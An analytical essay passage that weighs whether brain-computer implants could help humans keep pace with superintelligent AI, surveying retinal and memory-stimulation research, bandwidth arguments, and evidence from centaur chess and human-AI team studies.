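Zheng and Meister think blind people would do better with a computer that describes the scene aloud. People extract only about ten bits per second from what they see, so a device could leave out the raw image and report only what matters, such as who is in the room and where the door is. Speech can convey that without surgery. They say such a device was already practical in 2018, and AI has become much better at describing images since then.

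The usual reply is that blind people want to see. *Testing Vision is Not Testing For Vision* (2020) separates devices that restore vision from aids that do some of the same jobs without restoring it. Software that reads text aloud lets a blind person read, and a long cane helps them get around, but neither provides visual experience. *Patient Preferences for the PRIMA Retinal Prosthesis for Vision Restoration* found that about half of 196 people with macular degeneration would be "very likely" to use an implant for tasks such as recognising people, identifying money and reading street signs. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because a spoken description could help with all of those tasks.

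Better support comes from people who kept using implants that were of little practical help. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people "see" with retinal prostheses?*, found that Argus II remained tiring to use and may have had no practical function in daily life. Some users still valued it for what the researchers call "contemplative perception", which a running commentary wouldn't replace.

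Zheng and Meister seem to be right, though, that a few well-chosen bits of information matter most for getting around. Visually impaired guides in Egypt, interviewed for *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026), cared more about whether an obstacle was there than about what it was. Beyeler and Sanchez-Garcia propose a compromise in which AI picks out what matters for a task and the implant shows a simplified picture of it.

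Touch is a clearer case of a sensation that improves performance. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When they also used the force on the robot's fingers to control stimulation of the part of his brain that handles touch, his median time on a standard set of tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He saved most of the time while grasping objects, because he no longer had to judge by eye whether he had a grip. Jiang cites this as evidence that stimulation can provide a bodily sensation that a person uses to control an action. Healthy people already have that sensation in their own hands, so the result doesn't show a gain for them, except perhaps when they operate a machine at a distance.

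### Why not just read?

Some hope that a direct link to the brain would let people learn facts faster than they can through their eyes and ears. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument against this. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex that is highly adapted to extracting meaning from the signal and passing it on to other areas. If someone still takes a week to learn a chapter of organic chemistry, they are limited by how fast their brain can make sense of the data, not by how fast it arrives. Sending more data would help only if the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up most of the brain. An engineer who could replace that much of the brain would have built a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside the skull.

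The neuroscientist Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania, whom Brockmeier interviewed for *Brain-machine Interfaces*, thinks it is an illusion that people take in and put out large amounts of data. "We can see and read much faster than we can understand text", he told Penn Today. He prefers that people give a computer high-level commands and that it report back. He does not oppose implants, and he praised Neuralink's engineering in the same interview.

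Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superintelligence, make a similar point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Screens already bring information from the internet into the brain, they write, and the visual cortex is good at absorbing words from them. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect data in the right way with a person's existing thoughts, skills and unstated beliefs, rather than just deposit it somewhere in the brain. They don't call this impossible, but they think today's technology is nowhere near it.

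A proponent could fairly reply that the retina's 10 million bits per second are suited to images, not facts. A reader uses only a tiny part of that capacity, and spends effort on moving the eyes and recognising letters. An implant that went straight to the areas where people grasp meaning would skip those steps. But if understanding is slower than reading, as Kording says, skipping them would save little time. An implant could save much more only by doing the work of understanding too, which would require knowing how the person's brain represents what it understands.

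Bostrom also considers whether the brain could do this work itself, gradually learning to interpret data from an implant as babies learn to interpret signals from their eyes and ears. He argues that a brain flexible enough for that could learn just as well, without surgery, from the same data shown as a pattern on the retina or played as sound. This argument is strong for people whose senses work. It would fail if some part of the cortex learned much faster from direct stimulation than from the eyes, but a proponent of implants would have to find that part.

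### What it would take to write a fact

The amount of data would not stop an implant from loading knowledge into the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed ten bits every second for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could send that in a little over five minutes. The brain also has enough space. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the strengths of these connections could store at most 50 terabytes, thousands of times more than a lifetime of learning requires.

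Neuroscientists think memories are stored mostly in the strengths of the connections between neurons. An electrode makes neurons fire, which can change those connections only indirectly, by leading the brain to adjust them. To install a fact, an engineer would need to know which connections should change, by how much, and what activity would change them without disturbing anything else that the same neurons help to store.

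The right changes would also differ from one person to the next. A document opens on any computer because programmers agreed on a file format. Bostrom argues that brains have no such standard, since each develops its own way of representing concepts. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of his book, says this is why he thinks downloading from one brain to another is infeasible. Suppose an implant were to add the fact that a friend's sister has moved to Lisbon. For the fact to be useful, the implant would have to link it to this person's memories of the friend, their idea of Lisbon and what they know about moving house. Software might learn one person's format, but researchers have no way to elicit everything that person knows about Lisbon.

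The closest researchers have come to writing a memory into a brain is a 2013 experiment on mice by Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT. They genetically altered the mice so that the neurons active while a mouse explored a harmless box would later respond to light. They then put each mouse in a different box and gave it mild electric shocks while switching on those neurons with light. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze in fear. The researchers had created a false association without having to work out how a mouse's brain represents a box, because the mouse's own experience had picked out the neurons. If a person had never encountered a fact, no experience would have picked out the neurons, so researchers would have to work out how the brain represents that fact.

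None of this proves that writing facts into the brain is impossible. Jiang, who argues against uploading skills, says that writing factual knowledge directly is a separate question and leaves it open.

A convincing first demonstration would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could invent words for forty everyday objects and choose twenty at random to deliver through the implant, without telling the participant or the tester which ones. The next day the participant would pick the meaning of each word from four options. Someone who was guessing would get about five right in each set of twenty, so a score of fifteen on the delivered words and five on the others would be very hard to explain unless the implant had conveyed the meanings.

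The researchers would also have to show that the participant had not just read the answers, since an implant that spelled them out in phosphenes would pass the test. The stimulation should therefore produce no message that the participant notices, and the participant should be able to use the new words in sentences as well as recognise them. To support the enhancement claim, the method would then have to be faster than flashcards, which can teach twenty words in perhaps half an hour, and the comparison should include the time spent calibrating the implant.

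### The pianist's brain in another body

Jiang uses the term "input myth" for the idea that enough stimulation could produce instant ability. Musk's supporters sometimes imagine downloading a skill this way, like an app. In Jiang's example, engineers record the activity in a concert pianist's cortex and reproduce it exactly in a beginner's. The pianist's commands suit the pianist's own hands, so they would make a beginner with shorter fingers and weaker muscles hit the wrong keys with the wrong force. The pianist also listens to each note, feels the keys and corrects small errors, using expectations built over years of practice with one body. To work immediately, the copied pattern would have to match the beginner's muscles, senses, past experience and way of correcting mistakes.

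The same is true of skills that need no fine finger work, such as riding a bicycle. No fixed sequence of commands keeps a rider upright, because the right movement depends on how the bicycle is tilting at that instant. Learners feel the bicycle wobble and correct it, and after enough repetitions the system of brain, body and bicycle becomes stable. Jiang concludes that a skill is not a file stored in the cortex. Implants might still speed up practice by giving richer feedback or encouraging useful changes in the brain, but the person would still have to learn the skill.

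The argument works well against copying. It is weaker against an implant that computed a new pattern to suit the recipient, though this would need a very detailed model of the recipient's brain and body. The argument also covers only skills that involve the body, so Jiang's best examples are not the ones that matter most for the enhancement claim. To keep pace with a superintelligence, people would mostly need to get better at things like mathematics and programming, which don't depend on a person's muscles or balance. Those skills face the problem of individual formats instead.

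### How quickly a brain can learn new patterns

Every skill, physical or not, requires neurons to be active in suitable combinations. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues in Pittsburgh tested whether a brain can produce any combination on demand. Two monkeys controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex that recorded around 90 neurons or small clusters of neurons. The activity of these neurons rose and fell together so regularly that about ten patterns accounted for most of their shared activity.

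The researchers then changed the mapping, the rule that turned neural activity into cursor movement, and gave the monkeys some hours to regain control. If two neurons, A and B, almost always speed up and slow down together, a new mapping might move the cursor left instead of right when both are fast, which the monkey can manage with activity it already produces. Another mapping might move the cursor left only when A is fast and B is slow, a combination the monkey's brain hardly ever produces. With the full set of neurons, the monkeys quickly learned mappings that fitted their existing patterns and made little progress with those that didn't.

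In 2018 Matthew Golub and others in the same group found that monkeys who mastered a new mapping within a day had reused old patterns of activity for different movements, without producing new ones. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues, also from the group, gave monkeys several days of practice with mappings that didn't fit their existing patterns, and the animals developed new patterns that improved their control of the cursor. The limit that Sadtler's group found therefore affects how quickly monkeys learn, and practice can overcome it.

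These experiments are mildly encouraging for implants as training devices but discouraging for instant upload. Moving a cursor on a flat screen is a very simple skill, yet even with immediate feedback on every attempt, the monkeys needed days to develop the necessary brain activity. The experiments concern one small patch of motor cortex, so the timing may differ for abstract skills. The implants also only recorded neurons and did not stimulate them. A future implant might force neurons A and B into the missing combination straight away, but the monkey would not be controlling them. It would have the skill only once its own brain could produce the combination at the right moment, in response to what it saw and wanted.

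To test whether an implant transfers a skill or only helps people learn it, researchers could switch it off after a session of stimulation. If beginners who had never practiced then played the piano well on their first attempt, the implant would have given them the skill. If they played badly but went on to need only 50 hours of lessons, compared with 100 for a group given sham stimulation, the implant would have helped them learn.

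## Whether a faster connection would improve thinking

Premise 4 is that a fast connection to a computer would make the brain itself work better, in which case nobody would need to upload a skill. This sounds plausible partly because people use the word "enhancement" for several different benefits.

An implant can restore a lost function, as Casey Harrell's restored his ability to hold a conversation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay from MIT, likens this to mending "a broken wire between intention and action". An implant might also let someone communicate faster or access a tool more easily, for instance by consulting an AI without taking out a phone. A person could have all of these benefits and reason no better than before. Thinking better means solving problems you couldn't solve before, noticing a flaw you would have missed, or reaching an equally good answer with less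 thought. Premise 4 requires this kind of improvement, which is the only kind that counts here as cognitive enhancement.

### The phone test

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that an implant that just supplies information has to be "a lot better than smartphones" before most people will want it. The same standard suits the enhancement claim, provided that the phone gives access to the same AI as the implant. With a strong AI, either user would beat an unaided person at almost anything, so the implant user should be compared with the phone user.

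An implant adds little to messaging. Matthew MacDougall, Neuralink's head neurosurgeon, said in the Huberman Lab episode *Dr. Matthew MacDougall* that moving texting from a phone to an implant "requires no magic advance". He also imagined a more natural version that would let two people talk silently across a crowded room. One person's implant would decode the words they were thinking, and the other person would hear them through a device that vibrates the skull. That would be convenient, but the implant wouldn't give either person new ideas. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, expect that enhancement implants may do little more in the near term than control phone apps.

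Some philosophers would object that easier access to a tool can itself improve thinking. On the "extended mind" view, a notebook or phone that someone constantly relies on is part of that person's mind. Gordon and Seth think implants could extend the mind more directly than phones do. But if phones already extend the mind, an implant's benefit is still only what it adds to a phone.

Some implants would pass the test. Sandberg gives the example of one that controls its owner's weight, which no phone can do. MacDougall hopes that in his children's lifetime people will no longer have to read a Wikipedia article before they can think with the information in it. An implant that made this possible would also pass, but it would have to write knowledge into the brain, and nobody knows how to do that.

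### How much time a faster link saves

An implant that only connects its user to a computer mostly saves time. Suppose that a fraction p of a task consists of exchanging information with the computer. An implant makes this part s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A task that used to take one hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the whole task speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

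Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. If someone spends a fifth of a task typing and reading, and an implant makes that part 100 times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25. In an hour's work, 12 minutes of typing and reading shrink to about 7 seconds, but the other 48 minutes remain. An infinitely fast implant would save only another 7 seconds. To double the speed of the whole task, typing and reading must take up at least half of it.

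The figure of 1.25 also overstates the implant's benefit. An average typist can already enter text three times as fast by dictating to a phone, so part of the gain needs no surgery. And readers spend part of their reading time working out what the words mean, and an implant wouldn't shorten that part just by delivering the words faster.

A defender of Musk could reply that p will grow. As AI takes over more of the work, people will spend less time thinking and a larger share of their time communicating with the AI. Suppose an AI cuts the 48 minutes of thinking to 3, while the person still spends 12 minutes typing and reading. Then p is 0.8, and the implant makes the whole task nearly five times faster. This is a good argument for better interfaces. But if the person spends most of the 12 minutes checking the AI's work, an implant can save that time only by speeding up understanding. The person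 also does a sixteenth as much thinking as before, so the faster task is not a clear example of better thinking.

The interface matters more in tasks made up of many short exchanges. A chess player might consult a program about every promising move, taking two seconds to think of the move, three to enter it and one to read the evaluation. Entering and reading take two-thirds of the time, so a link 100 times faster would let the player check almost three times as many moves. Instant evaluations might also lead the player to ideas that would otherwise have been lost, an effect the formula leaves out. This is a real gain over a phone, but the program still evaluates the moves and might play better without the human.

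If people do some of their thinking while they type, an implant that removes the typing may also remove some of that thinking. Gordon and Seth suggest that putting a thought into words is partly how people come to have the thought, and they quote the old question, "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" Musk similarly said that compressing a thought into a few words may be good for people.

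In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a reply to investors in consumer implants, Serruya makes an evolutionary argument by comparing humans with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, and Serruya says they take in and put out information at effectively the same rate. But their brains are organised differently. Humans, for example, have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and circuits for language. Serruya concludes that even a perfect Neuralink would not make a bonobo think like a human.

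The comparison shows that a fast connection isn't enough for human-level thought, but a better tool may still help a brain that already has the right organisation. Pencil and paper, for example, let people do multiplications they can't do in their heads, without changing their brains. But the paper helps by holding the intermediate results, and putting it inside the skull wouldn't make it more helpful.

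### Bostrom's dilemma

Bostrom's argument about the retina is that extra data would help little unless nearly the whole brain improved too. On this view, an implant that leaves most of the brain as it is adds little, while one that replaces enough of the brain to help amounts to a human-level AI, which would not need to be implanted.

A proponent might reply that a human-level AI in the skull would keep the person involved, while one on a desk would be someone else. Whose thinking it is doesn't matter for Bostrom's question of which technologies could lead to superintelligence, but it does matter for the enhancement claim. Still, if the device did nearly all the thinking, it would be hard to say how the person was taking part.

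The dilemma is weaker against smaller changes, because a brain can be improved without being replaced. Someone may lose track of a long proof because they can't keep enough of it in mind at once. A larger working memory, the store that holds a few items for immediate use, might help them a great deal even if the rest of the brain stayed the same. How much it helped would depend on how much their working memory had limited them. By the formula for S, doubling the speed of something that takes up a tenth of a person's thinking time makes their thinking only 5% faster overall, while doubling the speed of something that takes up four-fifths makes it 67% faster.

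So Bostrom's argument leaves room for useful partial upgrades, but it is a stronger objection to the idea that such upgrades could keep humans level with a superintelligence. Each upgrade leaves part of the brain unchanged, and that part eventually limits performance, whereas engineers can redesign any part of a machine.

An implant might also change how the brain works, as caffeine does, without replacing any part of it. The change can be for the worse. Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants declined in verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory compared with controls. Researchers looking for improvements have mostly tried to strengthen memory.

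### Stimulating the memory system

Nearly everyone in these experiments has epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons temporarily place electrodes in these patients' brains to find where their seizures begin, and some patients agree to do memory tests while the electrodes are in place. Many of the experiments target the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming new memories, or the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of its input.

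In a 2012 study, seven patients had 64% better memory for things they learned during deep brain stimulation, according to Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory*. The result caused some excitement, but Joshua Jacobs of Columbia University was doubtful because other evidence suggested that this kind of stimulation would inhibit neurons. He and his colleagues therefore ran a larger test.

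Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, tested 49 patients using two memory tasks. In one, participants moved through a virtual space to find an object and later had to return to the same spot without the object there. In the other, they studied a list of words and then recalled it. During some of the learning periods, the researchers applied 50 pulses of current per second for about five seconds. On average, stimulating the entorhinal cortex made memory 9% less accurate, and stimulating the hippocampus made it 8% less accurate. No participant improved significantly.

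The 2016 result deserves more weight because it comes from seven times as many people, each of whom did eight times as many memory trials per session. In the earlier study, the objects also stayed visible during the recall test, so a participant could score well by happening to spot one. However, *Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, says that the two groups probably got different results because they stimulated slightly different places. The type of current may matter too. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (2017), Titiz, Hill and colleagues gave 13 patients weak current in short bursts through very fine electrodes, and the patients became better at recognising people they had seen before.

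Other researchers changed the timing. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, gave 25 patients lists of 12 nouns to study, then some arithmetic to distract them, and then asked them to recall the nouns. The system worked like this:

1. Over at least three sessions without stimulation, software learned which patterns of brain activity went with words that the patient later recalled and which went with words they later forgot.
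2. In later sessions, the software estimated the chance of recall as the patient studied each word.
3. If the estimate fell below 50%, the system stimulated the brain for half a second.

The estimates were rough. Given one word that a patient recalled and one that they forgot, the software ranked the two correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the probability of recall by 15%. Stimulating other areas did not improve recall.

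A 15% rise is small in absolute terms. Patients in the lateral temporal group recalled about 26% of the words in the sessions without stimulation, or 3.1 out of 12, and would recall 3.6 if every word benefited equally. Still, this shows that an implant can improve memory in a way that extra bandwidth can't. It gave the patients no information about the words, but briefly stimulated their brains at moments when they seemed to be learning badly.

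Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed data from 50 patients who had stimulation in the same region. Recall rose by 12.4% when the stimulation responded to signs of poor learning, but didn't change reliably when it was randomly timed. The results varied a good deal, and some patients did worse even with well-timed stimulation. Location explains part of this variation. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that stimulation helped specifically at sites near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

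A more ambitious method imitates the hippocampus's own signals. Neurons in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, pass signals to neurons in another part, CA1. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used a mathematical model to predict each patient's CA1 activity from their CA3 activity, then stimulated the hippocampus in the predicted pattern. In this pilot study, short-term memory improved by 35 to 37% over baseline, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The patterns also worked better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, which makes it less likely that just any electrical stimulation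 would have had the same effect.

The researchers described this as writing a memory code into the brain, but their model did not include what the patient was trying to remember. Some of the same team later tried to make the code specific to the type of image. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) created separate stimulation patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles for each of 14 patients. They applied the matching pattern while the patient looked at a picture, and tested recognition later. Memory changed significantly in only 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and it got worse in about a third of those. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their codes were not very accurate.

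### What the epilepsy studies show about healthy people

Half of Roeder's patients had intact memory, but nearly all the improvements occurred in those with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference. Well-timed stimulation raised recall by 21.5% among patients who normally recalled less than 30% of the words. Among those with better memories, the average gain was 2.8%, which could easily have been chance. Part of this difference might be a statistical artefact, since anyone who happens to do badly on the lists without stimulation will seem to improve on the others. But patients stimulated at random showed no such pattern, which is evidence that the artefact doesn't explain the whole difference.

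These findings suggest that stimulation mostly brings poor memory closer to normal, but they don't prove that it can't help healthy people. The 2.8% figure is uncertain, and the true effect could be a gain of nearly 10% or a small loss. Doctors had also chosen the electrode sites to find seizures, and sites chosen for memory might work better. On the other hand, stimulation might help epilepsy patients by correcting a disturbance that healthy brains don't have. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory".

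Even a large effect on memory in healthy people would need to offer something a phone doesn't, and a phone can already store a list of 12 nouns perfectly. Better memory would improve someone's thinking if it helped them notice, say, that today's problem resembles one they solved last year, but none of these experiments measured anything like that. A modest gain also might not require surgery. Marcello Ienca of the Technical University of Munich points to studies in which stimulation from a headset slightly improved concentration and memory, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in 2026.

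Modest gains would still be worth having. Sandberg suggests that a one-point rise in IQ across a society might be worth about 1% of its GDP, and he thinks people should probably try to make themselves smarter. But he doesn't expect greater intelligence to keep them ahead of machines, which can run very fast and in many copies at once.

### Implants designed for thinking

Some advocates of enhancement agree that today's implants won't make anyone more intelligent, and say this is because nobody designed them to. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, and Synchron, another implant company, places about 16 in a blood vessel. These are enough to detect an intended movement because software does the rest. To expand working memory or add general thinking capacity, these advocates want a few hundred million connections, reaching well beyond the motor cortex. Merge Labs is the existing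 company with goals closest to theirs.

That number looks sensible given the brain's own wiring. Roughly 200 million fibres join the brain's two halves, which work together so closely that people normally experience a single mind. If as many connections joined the brain to an artificial network, the brain might come to use the network as one more region. This would avoid Bostrom's objection to extra data, because the network would help interpret data instead of just delivering more of it. An expanded working memory would also pass the phone test, because a phone can display all thirty steps of a proof but the reader can still hold only a few of them in mind at a time.

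A device with 300 million electrodes would be very hard to build. If each electrode produced as much data as one of the N1's, together they would generate 60 trillion bits per second. Advocates expect such a device to need optical fibres, an external power supply and probably coolant flowing between the skull and a radiator. Merge Labs hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but molecules spread slowly and in all directions, and the skull distorts sound waves.

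Gordon and Seth think the scientific obstacles are greater still. Abilities such as memory rarely depend on a single region, and they involve chemical signals and non-neuronal cells as well as spikes. Gordon and Seth accept that machine learning could find useful patterns without a full theory of the brain, and that the brain adapts surprisingly well to unfamiliar inputs, especially in perception. They therefore find a new sense, such as sonar, more plausible than the ability to hold two conversations at once, which would probably require reorganising the whole brain and perhaps the body.

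Serruya also thinks that extra channels won't be enough. In Serruya's view, cognitive enhancement would need a new architecture, a parallel substrate with circuits like the brain's own that develops alongside the brain. This fits the comparison with the brain's two halves, which work together partly because they grew up connected. An artificial network that joined an adult brain would lack that shared history, and the brain would have to rewire itself extensively to use it.

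MacDougall, Neuralink's head surgeon, doubts that electrodes could help much with the rewiring. Brains lose some of their plasticity, the ability to change their connections, as people age. He told Huberman Lab that reversing this would require altering a trillion synapses in a similar way, and he doesn't expect electrodes that can reach so widely "in our lifetimes". He expects more from drugs, which can reach that widely. His doubts apply only to plasticity. In the same interview he saw no obvious reason why implants couldn't eventually connect to millions of neurons, and he hoped for a "full human expansion of human cognition into AI".

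His doubt may also be too strong. Andrew Huberman, the neurobiologist who interviewed him, described experiments in which Michael Merzenich and colleagues stimulated the nucleus basalis, a small brain structure, while playing a tone, and observed massive plasticity. Neurons there send fibres to much of the cortex, so an electrode there can affect many other areas. It is unknown whether this could help an adult brain absorb an artificial region.

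A young brain would have a better chance. MacDougall says that a baby who loses half its brain can still develop a high degree of function, because the remaining half takes over some of the lost half's work. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until implants can take advantage of a child's developing brain, according to Mint. A child could not consent to the operation, and if the method works only in a growing brain, it would not help Wang or any other adult who worries about falling behind.

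## What would count as keeping humans on an even footing

Suppose that implants did make people think better. Whether that would keep them level with a superintelligence depends on what "level" means, and Musk alone has described it as controlling AI, staying useful and going along for the ride. Most of what proponents hope for falls under one of five standards:

1. Equal speed: a person exchanges information as fast as an AI does.
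2. Equal ability: a person performs as well as an AI, without help from any AI outside their own head.
3. Parity: a hybrid performs as well as the same AI working alone.
4. Contribution: a hybrid performs better than the same AI working alone, so the marginal human contribution is above zero.
5. Control: people decide what the AI does, and can change or stop it.

Communicating as fast as an AI would do little by itself to put humans on an even footing with it. A chess novice talks as fast as a grandmaster but plays much worse. Matching an AI's speed would also be very hard. A chatbot that writes a thousand words in ten seconds produces about 500 bits per second by the measure used for the typist. That is nearly forty times the rate of human speech, and the chatbot's owner can run many copies at once.

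Equal ability is closest to what people ordinarily mean by keeping up, and AI can help people towards it by teaching them. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They kept the concepts that were absent from human games and seemed teachable, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters' performance improved, and they needed no machine at the board to benefit. But they are still far weaker than the best chess programs, as is every other human player.

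Parity is much easier to achieve than contribution. Anyone who copies a chess engine's moves plays exactly as well as the engine. Similarly, a hybrid of human and AI can keep pace with a superintelligence while the person in it does nothing, which meets the standard of parity but not that of contribution.

The passenger would contribute by noticing a closed road that the car's navigation system had missed. Contributing is different from having control. A passenger who only names the destination decides where the car goes but doesn't make it any faster. A person can also contribute without having control, like an employee who improves a company's products but has no say in what it makes.

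### Subtracting the AI

If P stands for performance on some task, H for the human and A for the AI, the marginal human contribution is

Δ = P(H + A) − P(A)

People often quote a more favorable figure, P(H + A) − P(H), which is how much better the human does with the AI than alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi call this "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for the amount by which a team beats its better member. When the AI is the better member, as a superintelligence would be at almost everything, synergy equals Δ.

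*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from a judgement task. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. Augmentation was 14 percentage points, so the people had good reason to feel that the AI had helped them. But Δ was minus 4 points, and anyone who wanted the most accurate answers should have used the AI alone.

A little algebra shows how this happens, and why it gets worse as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers, and spoils a fraction d of its right ones by overruling them. Then

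Δ = (1 − a)c − ad

If the AI is right 73% of the time, people who corrected 30% of its errors but spoiled 17% of its correct answers would end up right about 69% of the time. To improve on the AI's accuracy, a person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This minimum ratio is a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, so it rises to 99 if the AI is right 99% of the time and to 999 at 99.9%.

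A person can avoid doing harm by never overruling the AI, but then Δ is zero. A faster link would help only if people missed errors because they received the AI's answers too slowly or couldn't object in time. If they miss errors because they can't recognise them, a faster link won't change c or d.

### From centaurs to drawn games

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later he introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult chess engines during the game. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a freestyle tournament open to any team of people and computers. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010; passage reproduced in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010) that groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers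 at once. Two American amateurs with three computers won, which he attributed to their better process for working with the machines.

Freestyle tournaments continued until 2008. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. So for a few years Δ was above zero, even though the engines were already superhuman.

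Humans may have added little to the computers' play in freestyle chess tournaments, where players could consult engines. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked the moves from these tournaments with Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the hundred performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice, 85 came from the freestyle events. But when Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their mistakes, the freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the computers.

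By 2017 centaurs had almost lost their advantage over the best chess engines. They took the top two places in a large freestyle tournament that year, but Ozymandias called the gap negligible in *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, and wrote that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another contributor warned that so many games were drawn that mouse slips and lost connections would decide the results.

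In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and are allowed to use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship and, before that, using better research to beat opponents who had engines. In one earlier game, engines favoured castling because it won a pawn, but the defender could then block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that the engines could not foresee.

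Engines based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps. In the world final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make one opponent advance a pawn. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. Two more wins than losses were enough for the title, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses.

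The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, with 17 players and 136 games. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, with all ten wins following the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. None of the surviving players lost a game, and ten of them shared the title.

These results strongly suggest that the human in a chess hybrid now adds almost nothing, but they don't measure Δ directly, because no engine entered the final without a human partner. Chess also has a ceiling. If perfect play leads to a draw, nobody can improve on an engine that never loses. In mathematics or engineering there is always a better result to find, which leaves more room both for a human partner to contribute and for the AI to pull ahead.

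Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can contribute in other ways as chess engines improve. People stopped being useful for choosing moves, but they could still select, configure and tune the engines. When an AI is much better at a decision, they write, a human who intervenes has few chances to improve it and many to make it worse, but may still be valuable for setting objectives or handling exceptions.

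This is a fair point, but the new jobs may not last either. Freestyle players often contributed by deciding which engine to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice. Shoresh found something similar in simulation, by teaming a strong engine, Leela, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. Maia, the weaker partner, had a lot to offer in principle, but a network trained without chess expertise was better than an expert at recognising when to use each partner.

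In the comments on avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that games like chess, with limited options and no hidden information, are a poor guide to human endeavours in general. The writer Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had drawn general lessons from chess while centaurs were winning. Both have a point, and settling the question requires experiments on other tasks.

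### Teams of people and AI in other tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average).

For the enhancement claim, the average matters less than whether the human or the AI was stronger. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the findings, human-AI combinations outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was stronger, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combining the two reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. The overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023, so it was already unclear whether it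 applied to newer systems.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the same researchers' earlier analysis. As of October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If results follow a bell curve, a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations would put the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better member's results.

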